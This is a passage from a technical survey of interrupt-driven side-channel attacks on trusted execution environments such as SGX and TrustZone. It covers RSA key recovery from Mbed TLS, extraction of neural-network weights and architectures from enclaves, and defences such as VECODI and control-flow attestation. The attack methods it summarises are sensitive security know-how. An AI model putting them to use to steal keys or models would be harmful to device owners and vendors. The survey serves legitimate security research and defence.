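Branch predictors leak in a similar way. They record which way recent branches went so that the processor can guess the next one and start executing instructions early. On some processors, an attacker can test the predictor after an interrupt and infer which way the protected code branched.

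A third kind of trace comes from contention on the bus. If the processor and a DMA controller request the same bank of memory at the same time, one of them has to wait. An attacker who controls the DMA controller can measure that wait and learn that the protected code was using the memory at that moment. Unlike a cache, the bus keeps no record of earlier accesses, so the attacker has to measure the wait as it happens. On a single-core chip, the protected code occupies the core, so the attacker has to use timers and the DMA controller, which work without the processor.

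### From Intel's enclaves to TrustZone-A

SGX-Step, published in 2017, made single-stepping practical on Intel's SGX. It uses the processor core's timer to interrupt an enclave after each instruction. SGX also lets the operating system control the page tables, which record where each block of a program's memory is. A hostile operating system can therefore see which block the enclave is using at each step. *TrEEStealer* (2026), a paper on attacks against decision trees, describes how a later attack, CopyCat, combined single-stepping with this page information to reconstruct an enclave's exact path through its code.

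*SEV-Step* (2023) extended single-stepping to virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV. In one test, the attack recovered the key to an encrypted disk from a single run.

TrustZone-A is harder to interrupt this precisely. The Secure World has its own operating system and page tables, and when a core enters it, the Normal World loses control of that core and its private timer. *Load-Step* (Kou, He and colleagues, 2021) gets around this by sending the interrupts from a second core. The Normal World handles these interrupts, so the Secure World has to save its state and hand over the core each time. The attacker must control the Normal World's operating system, but TrustZone is supposed to withstand an attacker with that control.

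The team tested it on a HiKey 960, an eight-core single-board computer, running OP-TEE in the Secure World. In a benchmark, they could separate individual instructions that load data from memory. This is slightly coarser than stepping through every instruction, but enough to follow a program's memory accesses.

Their main target was Mbed TLS, an open-source cryptography library for small devices. To decrypt a message with RSA, the library raised it to the power of a secret number, processing up to six bits of that number at a time. For many six-bit patterns, it loaded a different precomputed value from a table. These values occupied different parts of the cache, so an attacker could tell from the cache which value the library had used and therefore which bits it was processing.

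Kou and colleagues recovered a full 4096-bit key from one decryption, using 12,157 interrupts, 7.4 seconds of observation and 5 seconds of analysis. With 9,283 interrupts, accuracy fell to 86.1%. They did not have to interrupt the decryption at every instruction because each table value left a trace in several parts of the cache.

The result also defeated a common countermeasure, exponent blinding. Instead of the secret exponent d, the library uses

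d′ = d + r(p − 1)(q − 1)

where p and q are the secret prime numbers behind the key and r is a new random number for each decryption. The result is the same, but the exponent is different every time, so an attacker can't combine observations from several decryptions. If one observation reveals all of d′, however, blinding is useless, because d′ itself decrypts messages. According to the project page, *Load Step* (2021), the developers of Mbed TLS rated the vulnerability as highly severe.

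### BUSted and the microcontroller bus

*Hand Me Your Secret MCU* (Pinto, 2023) presented BUSted, an attack that uses contention on the bus, and tested it on a simple smart lock application in the Secure World of two chips, with Cortex-M23 and Cortex-M33 processors. The attack challenged a long-held view among researchers that attacks through shared hardware were unlikely on microcontrollers, because most have small caches or none, and no elaborate branch predictors.

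The original attack did not interrupt the protected code. An attacker first runs the same application on their own board to learn how each secret-dependent path uses memory, then compares this pattern with measurements from the target. In the version that Barbosa, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) examined in *BUSted Second Stop!*, learning the pattern required a separate run for each clock cycle. A program of n cycles therefore needs n runs of n cycles each. On a processor that executes f cycles per second, this takes about

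n²/f seconds

For an AES encryption of 57,895 cycles on a 110 MHz Cortex-M33, the formula gives 30 seconds, which matches the measured time. An RSA operation of 220 million cycles would take 14 years. (The paper describes the growth as linear, but its figures fit the square.)

Barbosa and colleagues then added interrupts so that one run could supply measurements at many points. This reduced the time to 50 milliseconds for AES and 24 minutes for RSA. But in a test with 1,000 memory accesses on the Cortex-M33, a single run with interrupts detected only 16.9% of the contention that the slower method had found, so the team had to combine several runs to fill the gaps.

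The researchers did not extract a key. Their AES measurements differed when they encrypted different messages, but they could not tell whether secret-dependent behaviour caused the differences. The experiment therefore supports the claim that interrupts make bus measurements much faster, but it does not show how much those measurements reveal about real cryptographic code.

Arm replied to BUSted in 2023 that the attack was not a failure of the architecture's protection and would work on any code whose execution path depends on a secret, according to Computing. STMicroelectronics said that only applications whose execution path or memory accesses depend on a secret were affected, and that it did not claim to protect against such attacks. These replies fairly describe the protection TrustZone offers, but they leave every developer of secure software responsible for removing such dependencies.

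### M-Step on TrustZone-M

Experienced developers can miss some of the leaks that hostile interrupts expose. In *M-Step*, presented at USENIX Security in August 2026, Rodrigues, Bognar and colleagues describe a single-stepping framework for TrustZone-M and use it to find new leaks in Mbed TLS.

Cortex-M processors have precise timers and predictable behaviour, which should help an attacker, but they lack the page tables that attackers on larger processors use to work out where a protected program is in its code.

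Unlike the processor in the password example, a Cortex-M processor also abandons or pauses some multi-cycle instructions to respond to interrupts faster. An abandoned instruction has to start again, so an interrupt that arrives too early may stop the program before it makes any progress. If the interrupt arrives too late, several instructions may run before the program stops. The delay before the handler starts is also harder to interpret, because the processor doesn't always finish the current instruction first.

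Rodrigues and colleagues found that this delay reveals enough about the interrupted instruction to keep later interrupts synchronized with the program. Earlier researchers had dismissed the delay as a source of information on these chips.

The attacker must control Normal World software, including a timer and its interrupts, but does not need physical access to the device or to break TrustZone's memory protection. On most microcontrollers, a flaw in any part of the Normal World's firmware may give the attacker that control.

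The experiments used a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, the same Cortex-M33 board on which Kiri and colleagues tested protected inference. In their *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*, Rodrigues and colleagues report that the framework stepped through functions reliably and that a negligible number of interrupts let more than one instruction execute.

They then tested four sources of leakage:

- division, which takes longer for some numbers than for others
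- differences in duration between other instructions
- the instruction cache
- contention on the bus

For each source, the researchers built a covert channel, in which one program is written to send information and another to receive it. These channels prove that information can cross the boundary between the two worlds, but they don't show how much an ordinary program would leak, since it isn't written to send anything.

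The attacks on Mbed TLS provide that evidence for one kind of program. Rodrigues and colleagues recovered complete RSA private keys while the library was generating a key and while it was importing one. Each attack needed only one run, which matters particularly for key generation because the device creates a new secret each time and the attacker can't observe the same one twice.

The leaks came from two routines, one for modular inversion and one for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. According to Mbed TLS's advisory, *Side channel in RSA key generation and operations (SSBleed, M-Step)* (2025), the second routine was vulnerable only with certain compilers, so a developer may be unable to tell from the source code whether the compiled program leaks. The library's elliptic-curve code was not affected because it masks its secrets with random values before using the vulnerable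 routine.

A separate team had found the same weakness with SSBleed, an attack that used a different channel, a predictor in some newer Arm processors, and needed only ordinary code on the same core. This supports Arm's view that the problem lies in the protected software, but it also means the same software can leak on several kinds of hardware. Mbed TLS rated the vulnerability medium and fixed it in version 3.6.5, which it recommended to users in October 2025. Devices with older versions stay vulnerable until their makers update them.

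Both of M-Step's end-to-end attacks targeted the Mbed TLS cryptography library, not a neural network. The library's RSA routines leaked their keys because their path through the code depended on the key, so the attacks do not show that an attacker could recover a network's weights the same way.

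## What interrupted inference reveals about a network

A neural network follows mostly the same path through its code regardless of its secrets, unlike the RSA routines in Mbed TLS. A fully connected layer with 100 inputs and 10 neurons performs 1,000 multiplications whatever its weights and inputs, usually in the same order. An attacker who single-steps through the layer sees the same sequence of instructions every time, which reveals the layer's size but not its weights.

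After a neuron adds up its weighted inputs, it passes the sum through an activation function, which allows the network to learn nonlinear relationships. The most common one, ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. If the compiler implements that choice as a branch, an attacker who can tell which way the branch went learns the sign of the sum.

Other activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, use the exponential function to map the sum to a fixed range. Mathematical libraries often have separate code for very large, very small and ordinary inputs, so the path through the library shows roughly how large the sum was. If a program instead looks up the result in a precomputed table, the address it reads depends on the sum. At the end, many classifiers compare each score in turn with the highest so far, with a branch for each comparison.

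A decision tree, by comparison, consists almost entirely of branches. Each step compares one input with a stored threshold, so the branches the code takes reveal the path through the tree. The attack in *TrEEStealer* could reconstruct whole trees, including every threshold, from SGX and AMD's SEV. A branch in a neural network reveals only a little about a sum of many weights, and this information is most useful to an attacker who can choose the inputs.

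### What a ReLU neuron gives away

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Before the activation function, it computes

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b is a constant called the bias. With w = (2, −1) and b = 1, the sum is 2x₁ − x₂ + 1. Its sign changes where the sum is zero, which is along the line x₂ = 2x₁ + 1. Doubling the weights and the bias gives w = (4, −2) and b = 2.

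| Input (x₁, x₂) | Sum for w = (2, −1), b = 1 | Sum for w = (4, −2), b = 2 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 2 | Positive |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | On the line |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 0 | On the line |
| (0, 2) | −1 | −2 | Negative |

Doubling a neuron's weights and bias doubles its sums but leaves their sign the same for every input. An attacker who sees only the sign can't distinguish a neuron from one whose weights and bias are all multiplied by the same positive number. The inputs at which the sign changes therefore determine the weights and bias only up to scale.

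This ambiguity in scale rarely matters to a thief, because the next layer's weights can compensate for it and the copy can still compute the same function as the original.

### Copying networks from TrustZone

In *TrustZoneTunnel*, Xu, Ding and Fei (2024) used this leak against networks in the Secure World of a Raspberry Pi 3B+. Their attacker controls the Normal World's operating system and chooses the network's inputs, but never sees its outputs. The attacker also has to know where the relevant branches are, and the team found these using the source code and the compiled program.

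The team interrupted the network with Load-Step and then examined the branch predictor, which the two worlds share, to learn which way the protected code had branched. They first tried this on an RSA routine from Mbed TLS and recovered all 4,096 bits of a private key from one run, which took about 200 seconds and ten million interrupts.

The target networks ran on Trusted-DNN, an existing design for inference in TrustZone. Xu and colleagues observed the branches taken in ReLU and in the final comparison of class scores. Because the comparison depends only on differences between scores, an attacker can treat one score as zero. In the paper's example, this reduces the unknown values in a three-class output layer from nine to six.

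The names of the fully connected networks in the table give the number of inputs, then the number of neurons in each layer.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Normal inference | Interrupted inference | Implied total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 2¹³ (8,192) | 79 ms | 238 ms | 32 minutes |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 2¹⁴ (16,384) | 86 ms | 517 ms | 2.4 hours |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 2¹⁵ (32,768) | 95 ms | 836 ms | 7.6 hours |
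| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 2¹⁷ (131,072) | 145 ms | 1.7 s | 2.6 days |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 2¹⁹ (524,288) | 0.5 s | 3.9 s | 24 days |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2²¹ (2,097,152) | 1.8 s | 13.6 s | 330 days |
| LeNet-5 | 44,426 | 2²⁰ (1,048,576) | 265 ms | 11.6 s | 141 days |

*Results from Xu and colleagues, except the last column, which multiplies the number of queries by the time for an interrupted inference.*

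The paper labels the interrupted times as attack times, but each must refer to a single inference, because a million queries to LeNet-5 would take more than three days even without interrupts. At the interrupted speed, copying the largest fully connected network would take most of a year on one board, so the team may have calculated or simulated some of the query counts. The attack looks practical for networks with a few thousand parameters and very slow for larger ones.

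In Xu and colleagues' results, the number of queries tracks the number of parameters more closely than the number of neurons, although they write that it grows with the number of neurons. The 784-32-1 network has fewer neurons than 10-20-20-1 but needs 32 times as many queries, because each hidden neuron has 784 weights. Across the table, the attack takes between 21 and 39 queries per parameter.

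The new attack's main advantage is that it works when the device hides its outputs. Earlier attacks without a side channel need the network's numerical outputs. The new attack used between a ninth and a third as many queries as those attacks on the four smallest networks, but about 1.7 times as many on the two networks with 784 inputs.

The interrupts are also easy to notice because they slow inference. The slowdown is about tenfold according to the paper, but its table shows a range from 3 times for the smallest network to 44 times for LeNet-5. At 44 times slower, a camera that normally classifies several images a second would need more than 11 seconds for each one.

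The paper calls the copies high-fidelity but gives no figures for errors in the weights or for agreement with the original, so their quality is uncertain. LeNet-5 is also the only network in the table with several classes to compare. The other six have one output, so the final comparison reveals nothing about them.

The choice of board also weakens the demonstration. As in the Smart-Zone experiment, the Raspberry Pi 3 did not actually protect secure memory, so an attacker with the same privileges could in principle read the weights directly. The result matters for other devices that use the same Cortex-A53 processor and have memory protection that works. Xu and colleagues examined four other processors, including the Cortex-A72 in the Raspberry Pi 4, and found that their predictors work differently. They expect the attack to transfer easily to older Arm designs but to need changes on newer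 ones, though they tested stealing a network only on the Cortex-A53.

### What the exponential function adds

In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) attacked TensorFlow Lite Micro, a framework for microcontrollers, but ran it inside an Intel SGX enclave. They chose this framework because it depends on few outside libraries, which makes it easy to fit into an enclave. Their attacker has full control of the operating system, knows the program and the network's architecture, and can submit any input, but needs neither physical access nor the network's outputs.

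The attack used SGX-Step to single-step the enclave and count the instructions it executed on each memory page. Intel's enclave library handles the exponential function in 11 cases. If the input is above about 88.7, for example, the result is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, and the function returns early. The instruction count therefore shows when a neuron's sum crosses certain known values.

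This gives the attacker more information than the sign they get from ReLU. A neuron with two inputs has several parallel boundary lines instead of one, and larger weights bring those lines closer together. The spacing reveals the scale of the weights, which ReLU hides, so Spielman and colleagues could recover their actual values.

Their main target predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer has 100 neurons and 1,200 parameters. The layer's activation is the plain exponential function, an unusual choice the team made because it shows the leak most clearly. They recovered all 1,200 parameters, with an average error of 0.8% using 20 queries per parameter and 0.04% using 55.

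A few weights were recovered much less accurately. If the paper gives maximum errors in the same unit as the averages, the largest error was 450% after 20 queries per parameter and 15% after 55. The team suspects that rounding problems in neurons with very small weights caused these errors. Such weights contribute little to the network's output, so a large relative error in one of them may do little harm to the copy.

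The attack is fast enough to be practical on a network of this size. In a log from the paper, 1,439 runs took 953 seconds. At that speed, the 24,000 queries for the less precise version would take between four and five hours.

A second, smaller network with two inputs, hidden layers of four and eight neurons, and one output used the more common sigmoid function. Here the leak came from TensorFlow Lite's own code, which handles very large and very small sums separately before it calls the math library. The attack recovered the first layer with an average error of less than 0.01% after 30 queries per parameter.

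The attack did not recover the second layer. A sigmoid's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the attacker can send only a narrow range of values into the next layer, and many neurons there never reach a useful threshold. The team found some thresholds in the second layer but couldn't determine the signs they needed to calculate its weights. How many layers the attack can recover therefore depends on the network's activation functions and weights.

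Spielman and colleagues then checked common libraries for this kind of leak by looking for branches and memory accesses that depend on the input.

| Framework and mathematical library | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite Micro, SGX library, no optimisation | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro, SGX library, default optimisation | No leak found | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
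| TensorFlow Lite Micro, standard Linux library, default optimisation | No leak found | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite | No leak found | Leaks | No leak found | No leak found |
| TensorFlow | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found |
| PyTorch | No leak found | Not applicable | Leaks | No leak found with AVX |

*Results from Spielman and colleagues. Softmax converts the scores for all classes into probabilities. AVX is a set of Intel instructions that process several numbers at once.*

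The larger frameworks do better mainly because they are built for speed. Instructions that process several numbers at once work best without branches, so code written for them tends to avoid branches. ReLU in TensorFlow Lite Micro is safe from this attack only because the compiler's default setting produces code without a branch. That code may still leak in other ways, and the survey did not measure whether individual instructions take longer for some values than for others.

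The survey also suggests that TrustZoneTunnel's result may not apply to other software. Xu and colleagues attacked a program whose ReLU contained a branch. If TensorFlow Lite Micro had performed the same calculation with its default settings, the branch predictor would probably have revealed nothing about the sign of the input.

### Recovering the architecture from instruction timings

Both attacks assume that the attacker already knows the network's architecture. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) recovers the architecture from the part of the program's execution path that does not depend on the weights. A convolutional layer calls different functions from a fully connected one, and a layer with more filters repeats its loops more often.

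The attack ran on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-10700 processor and SGX. The attacker, who controlled the operating system and could run the network repeatedly, interrupted the enclave after each instruction and measured how long that instruction took. One measurement reveals little, because many instructions take about the same time, but a long series forms a pattern. A second neural network, trained on such patterns, identified which function was running, and a statistical model then estimated the path within certain functions. The number of loop repetitions revealed details such as filter sizes.

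For each of three software libraries, the researchers trained these tools on 300 randomly generated networks and tested them on 100 others. Accuracy for each network is the share of its architectural details that the attack identified correctly.

| Library | Average accuracy | Worst network | Number of filters correct | Size of max-pooling window correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% | 75.0% | 96% | 71% |
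| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% | 68.2% | 89% | 58% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% | 65.5% | 83% | 72% |

*Results from Park and colleagues. Max pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window.*

The attack found the correct number of layers in every test. Sizes were harder to recover, especially for pooling layers. Only one function in Darknet reveals the pooling window size, so a measurement error can't be corrected using another function.

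The training and test networks used layer arrangements from the same 24 templates and drew their settings from the same fixed lists, so the averages may be too optimistic for unfamiliar designs. Two well-known networks outside the templates, LeNet and VGG-7, provide a better check. The attack identified all of LeNet's layer types but got the settings of two layers wrong. For VGG-7, its only mistake was the type of one activation function.

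The recovered architecture also made adversarial examples more effective. The team generated examples on a network with that architecture and tested them on 500 images of clothing. The examples fooled LeNet 57.8% of the time, compared with 34% for the best of four well-known substitute architectures. They fooled VGG-7 83.4% of the time, compared with 46% for the best of the four. Hu and colleagues obtained a similar gain from memory traffic.

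Removing the branches in activation functions would not prevent this attack, because the program would still have to call each layer's functions and repeat its loops in a sequence that depends on the architecture.

### How much the attacker must know about the software

These results all depend on detailed knowledge of the program inside the protected environment. Park and colleagues assume that the attacker has the compiled program and the exact version of the library it uses. Someone then has to work out by hand how the library's loops relate to the network's settings. They have to repeat the manual parts of that analysis for each new version, but this usually takes less effort because most of the code stays the same.

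Spielman and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that an attacker knows an enclave's program, because SGX does not hide it by default. Many small devices also use open-source frameworks, so an attacker can study most of the code without opening the product. The exact build is harder to obtain. Compiler settings determine whether ReLU contains a branch, and a different math library may divide the exponential function into different cases.

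A manufacturer could make an attack take more work by keeping the build secret, but every customer receives the same firmware. Once someone extracts it from one device, the analysis applies to every device running that version.

### From SGX to microcontrollers

No one appears to have published a single-stepping attack on a neural network running on a microcontroller. M-Step gives an attacker the necessary control over interrupts on TrustZone-M, but Rodrigues and colleagues used it against cryptographic code. The results from SGX therefore have to serve as indirect evidence, and some apply to microcontrollers better than others.

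Architecture recovery seems the most likely to work. Park and colleagues argue that their method needs only a series of instruction timings and could extend to TrustZone, although they did not test this. The predictable timing of microcontrollers should help the attacker. However, many products use a published architecture, in which case the attack reveals little that is secret.

Recovering weights is less certain on microcontrollers. Spielman and colleagues relied on SGX's page tables, which Cortex-M processors lack, and TrustZoneTunnel relied on a branch predictor, which most microcontrollers don't have. An attacker would instead have to infer the execution path from instruction timings or bus contention.

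Quantisation also affects the attack on the exponential function, which uses very large or very small inputs to push a neuron's sum to extreme values. A network that accepts only 8-bit integers limits these inputs. Spielman and colleagues expect quantisation or any other input restriction to rule out their fast method, leaving a slower one that recovers only part of the weights. However, an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so an attacker needs much less precision to identify it exactly.

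Some features of small devices favour the attacker. Spielman and colleagues note that such a device may have room for only a basic mathematical library, and may lack the instructions that encourage code without branches. Many microcontrollers also have no hardware for floating-point numbers, so software carries out each multiplication as a short routine. That routine may contain branches, so even the arithmetic may not follow a fixed path.

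The closest published experiments on microcontrollers measured power or time without single-stepping. *Leaky Nets* (2021) demonstrated attacks on a Cortex-M0+ and a RISC-V chip, neither of which has floating-point hardware. ReLU leaked negligible information on both. This agrees with the survey's finding that ReLU is often the safest of the common activation functions, but does not rule out a leak through another channel.

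An attacker can identify the activation functions a network uses on these chips even without interrupting inference. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) considers an attacker who times each evaluation and compares the results with measurements of known functions. This reveals less than the network's weights would, but it requires only repeated timing measurements.

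### A comparison with power measurements

An attacker who holds the device can measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions instead of interrupting it. Those signals come from the arithmetic, so they can reveal weights even if the program has no secret-dependent branches. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) recovered a weight of 2.453 from a Cortex-M3 running a network with known inputs. The attack needed twice as many measurements as on a simpler 8-bit microcontroller.

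Recovering a whole network this way is far harder. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. The simulated recording, or trace, gave the exact number of bits that changed at each step of every sum. The target was an image classifier with about 550,000 weights in eight layers, stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers.

Even 150,000 such traces did not yield every weight exactly, whereas an equally perfect attack on AES recovers the key with fewer than ten. The researchers give two main reasons for the difference.

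One reason is rounding. Neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart, so if a running sum is 8 and the next product is 0.0010 or 0.0011, the stored result is 8 in both cases, and the attacker cannot distinguish the two weights from the trace. The other reason is that a classifier gradually discards the differences between its inputs, so deep layers receive less varied data, which gives the attacker fewer chances to tell similar weights apart.

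A useful copy required much less. About 5,000 noise-free traces produced a model that matched the original's 84.45% accuracy, because later rounding or ReLU often removed the effects of small errors in the weights. The number of traces needed rose steeply with depth. VGG-11, which has 11 layers, needed 20,000 traces, and 200,000 traces were not enough for ResNet-18, which has 21 layers.

When the researchers kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, they needed less training data to approach the original network's accuracy than if they had started from scratch. A first layer taken from an enclave might help a thief in the same way, but Spielman and colleagues left that to future work.

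With realistic noise, the simulated attack largely failed by the second layer. Using 12.24 million traces of a larger network, EfficientNet-B0, it recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly but only 1.74% of the second layer's. The researchers estimated the noise from earlier measurements of a graphics processor. A microcontroller performs far fewer calculations at once, so it may be easier to measure.

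Interrupt attacks reveal much less of the computation than a power probe does, but they reveal it more clearly, because a branch either happened or did not, and on SGX the attacker can see which with almost no noise. That helps to explain how Spielman and colleagues recovered a complete first layer with 24,000 queries on real hardware, while the power attack failed on a first layer even with millions of simulated traces. However, the networks were very different in size, and neither result covers the 8-bit networks common on microcontrollers. Qaiss and colleagues suggest that a quantised network may be easier to copy from power measurements, because integer sums do not lose small differences to rounding, but they did not test this.

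## Defences against hostile interrupts

An attacker who interrupts a protected program learns about it from where it pauses and how long each step takes. A device can block interrupts while a network runs, accept them and check that they did not change the program's control flow, or run code whose steps and timing do not depend on the weights.

Blocking interrupts is easier on a microcontroller than on a larger processor. On TrustZone-M, the Secure World can disable the Normal World's interrupts. *AEX-NStep* notes that Intel's SGX, by contrast, cannot make an enclave uninterruptible.

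### How VECODI runs a network with interrupts off

VECODI, which Kiri and colleagues published in June 2026, runs the inference code in Normal World memory rather than in the Secure World. The Secure World closes that memory to other software before and after each inference.

The model's owner first decides which layers to keep private, possibly all of them. The device stores the code, the public layers and the encrypted private layers in ordinary flash. The Secure World holds the decryption key, a hash (a short fingerprint) of the code and model, and a limit on the number of inferences. A session then runs as follows:

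1. The Secure World recomputes the hash and stops if anything has changed.
2. It closes a region of ordinary RAM to the Normal World and decrypts the private layers into it.
3. When a request for an inference arrives, it checks the user's signature and the number of inferences left.
4. It disables interrupts and sets aside a stack for the inference code.
5. It opens the region by marking it non-secure, and starts the code, which reads the sensor and runs the network.
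6. When the code finishes, the Secure World erases the stack, closes the region and turns interrupts back on.
7. If the user asked for proof, it signs a statement that ties the result to this code and model.

The device can run many inferences in one session. When the session ends, the Secure World erases the private layers and returns the memory to the Normal World.

The weights are most exposed while the network runs, because they are decrypted and held in memory that TrustZone treats as non-secure, where any Normal World code could read them. They stay secret only because the chip has a single core and no other code runs on it during inference. If an interrupt arrived, a Normal World handler would run while that memory was still accessible and could copy the weights.

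In a design that keeps the network in the Secure World, the same interrupt would reveal only timing and traces in shared hardware. An interrupt is therefore far more harmful in VECODI, which depends on none arriving. As long as none arrives, single-stepping is also impossible.

Switching off interrupts does not stop DMA transfers, so the region must also stay closed to the Normal World's peripherals during inference. Kiri and colleagues assume a DMA controller that can enforce such rules, but they discuss only interrupts in their security argument for this stage. A reset mid-inference could also leave weights in ordinary RAM, so they propose that the device erase that RAM at start-up.

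### What VECODI costs and what its tests covered

VECODI needs 1,523 lines of code in the Secure World, compared with 34,865 for a version that runs the whole network there. VECODI's count stays the same if a developer changes the network or the sensor. A flaw in the inference code could still leak the model or produce a wrong result, but it could not expose the keys in the Secure World.

An inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds, only 0.83 more than in the version used for comparison. That version ran in the Normal World, because the whole model did not fit in the board's secure RAM. Some other steps take longer:

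| Operation | How often | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a user and a limit | When the owner changes them | 457.03 ms |
| Checking the code and decrypting the private layers | Once per session | 76.57 ms |
| Signing a proof | Once per proven result | 230.38 ms |
| Erasing the private layers | Once per session | 2.64 ms |

*Results from Kiri and colleagues.*

A signed proof adds about a fifth to the time of an inference. Kiri and colleagues do not count this as overhead because the comparison version would also have to sign its results. Secret keys shared between the device and the verifier would need less computation than public-key signatures, but anyone able to check a proof could then also forge one.

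The limit on inferences offers some protection against attacks that need many queries, such as Spielman and colleagues' attack, which needed 24,000 queries to copy one layer. VECODI also reads its input directly from the sensor, so an attacker can't feed the network arbitrary numbers but could still choose what to put in front of a camera.

Kiri and colleagues tested the design with one attempt at each kind of attack they considered. The hardware stopped Normal World code from reading the private layers and from overwriting the protected program. The Secure World rejected a repeated request, a request beyond the limit and one with a forged model identity.

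None of these tests involved interrupting a running network, so the claim that interrupts cannot expose the weights rests only on plausible reasoning about the design. The threat model also excludes side channels, fault injection and denial of service. Some side-channel attacks, such as the original BUSted, work without interrupts.

### What the rest of the device misses

The 0.83 milliseconds do not include the harm to other programs on the same chip. If interrupts stay off for the whole 1,161.76 milliseconds of an inference, a task due every 10 milliseconds misses about 116 runs.

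Interrupts may be off for somewhat less than the reported time, because VECODI checks the user's signature before disabling them and the reported time may include that check. If the check takes as long as registering a user, interrupts are off for about 0.7 seconds and the task misses about 70 turns. With a real camera, however, the whole process took 1,428.42 milliseconds, partly because the code had to fetch the image with interrupts off.

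Blocking interrupts also makes the device lose track of time. Many microcontrollers run a real-time operating system, which switches between tasks on a strict schedule and keeps time by counting ticks, the interrupts a timer sends at fixed intervals. If a tick arrives while interrupts are off, the processor records that one is waiting. But it has only one bit for this, so it loses any further ticks, as Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*.

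Suppose ticks come every T milliseconds, the last one came φ milliseconds before the block, and the block lasts A milliseconds. The number of lost ticks is

max(0, ⌊(φ + A)/T⌋ − 1)

A block shorter than the interval between ticks loses no ticks. If ticks come every millisecond and a block of 1,161.76 milliseconds starts 0.4 milliseconds after one, the system counts only one of the 1,162 ticks that fall due during the block, and its clock falls 1.16 seconds behind. A device that ran one such inference a minute would lose about 28 minutes a day.

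Joia Neto and colleagues measured this drift on a Cortex-M33 with two common operating systems, FreeRTOS and Zephyr. They set the tick to 0.1 milliseconds and ran two security services that block interrupts.

| Service | Average time lost, FreeRTOS | Average time lost, Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a software update of 128 KB | 2,910 ms | 2,917.2 ms |
| Checking 256 KB of flash for changes | 238 ms | 202 ms |

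*Results from Joia Neto and colleagues.*

A simulation tested the effect of such clock drift on a motor controller that adjusts the voltage every 20 milliseconds. Short blocks occurred 100 times a second, and each made the clock miss one tick. After ten seconds, the controller was running about 100 milliseconds late. The average error in the motor's speed rose from 1.07 to 4.11 radians per second, on a target of around 100. In another test, a single 19-millisecond block made a motor stray up to 3.21 degrees from its proper position. The controller received no error message in either test because it was on time by its own clock.

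The Secure World can handle and count timer ticks while a protected service runs. When the service ends, it updates the operating system's clock, wakes any overdue tasks and advances the timers. This takes 118 lines of code for FreeRTOS and 280 for Zephyr. Handling each tick takes 120 or 172 processor cycles, which is between one and two microseconds at the 110 MHz of VECODI's test board. The clock drift disappeared in every test, and both motors behaved as if nothing had blocked the interrupts.

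However, a correct clock does not recover missed motor adjustments. The 19-millisecond block ended just before the next adjustment was due, so the controller could still make it on time. A block as long as a VECODI inference would span 58 adjustments. Joia Neto and colleagues say that their method cannot make an impossible schedule feasible.

A developer might shorten the periods when interrupts are blocked by dividing the inference into pieces. Between pieces, the Secure World would close the region and let the waiting interrupts run. If each pause added VECODI's full overhead of 0.83 milliseconds, pausing every 10 milliseconds would lengthen an inference by about 96 milliseconds, or 8%. The device would control when to pause, so an attacker could not step through the code. The Secure World would have to preserve the stack between pieces instead of erasing it. Kiri and colleagues have not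 built such a version.

### Accepting interrupts and checking the program's path

Some programs can't run without interrupts. Kiri and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that VECODI does not work with a sensor that signals new data by interrupt. They also suggest collecting several inputs and classifying them in one call, which would require fewer signatures but keep interrupts disabled even longer.

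Another approach is control-flow attestation, in which a device proves to a remote verifier which path a program took. Extra instructions at each branch call the Secure World, which records the destination in a log. The device signs the log, and the verifier checks it for jumps the program should never make.

Interrupts undermine this evidence. A malicious handler can change the address where the paused program resumes, making it skip instructions. If the skipped instructions include no branch, the log matches that of an honest run. *ISC-FLAT* (Joia Neto and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) demonstrated the problem and proposed a solution for TrustZone-M.

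One defence sends every interrupt first to a small dispatcher in the Secure World. The dispatcher saves the paused program's state where the handler cannot change it, and then starts the handler. When the handler ends, the dispatcher checks that the program resumes at the right place with the right state. The device therefore does not have to trust its handlers, which may come from many suppliers. The paper describes the overhead on a Cortex-M33 as "quasi-negligible" compared with an earlier method that could not accept interrupts safely.

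PEARTS, a 2025 design that Kiri and colleagues cite, does something similar for proofs of execution, which show that a particular function ran from start to finish and produced a particular output. It also uses TrustZone-M, and it lets a real-time operating system switch to other tasks while the function runs, even if an attacker has compromised the system.

Both designs protect the evidence that a program ran correctly. For a neural network, that would help a verifier reject a forged result, such as a false report that the road is clear. Neither design keeps the weights secret. The monitored program runs in the Normal World, where an interrupt handler may be able to read its memory. A handler that reads the weights and then returns properly would pass every check.

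The log can itself reveal information about a model. If the compiled ReLU function contains a branch, the log records whether the branch was taken, which reveals the sign of each neuron's sum. TrustZoneTunnel extracted the same information from the branch predictor. An owner who wants to keep the weights secret would have to encrypt the log or remove such branches from the code.

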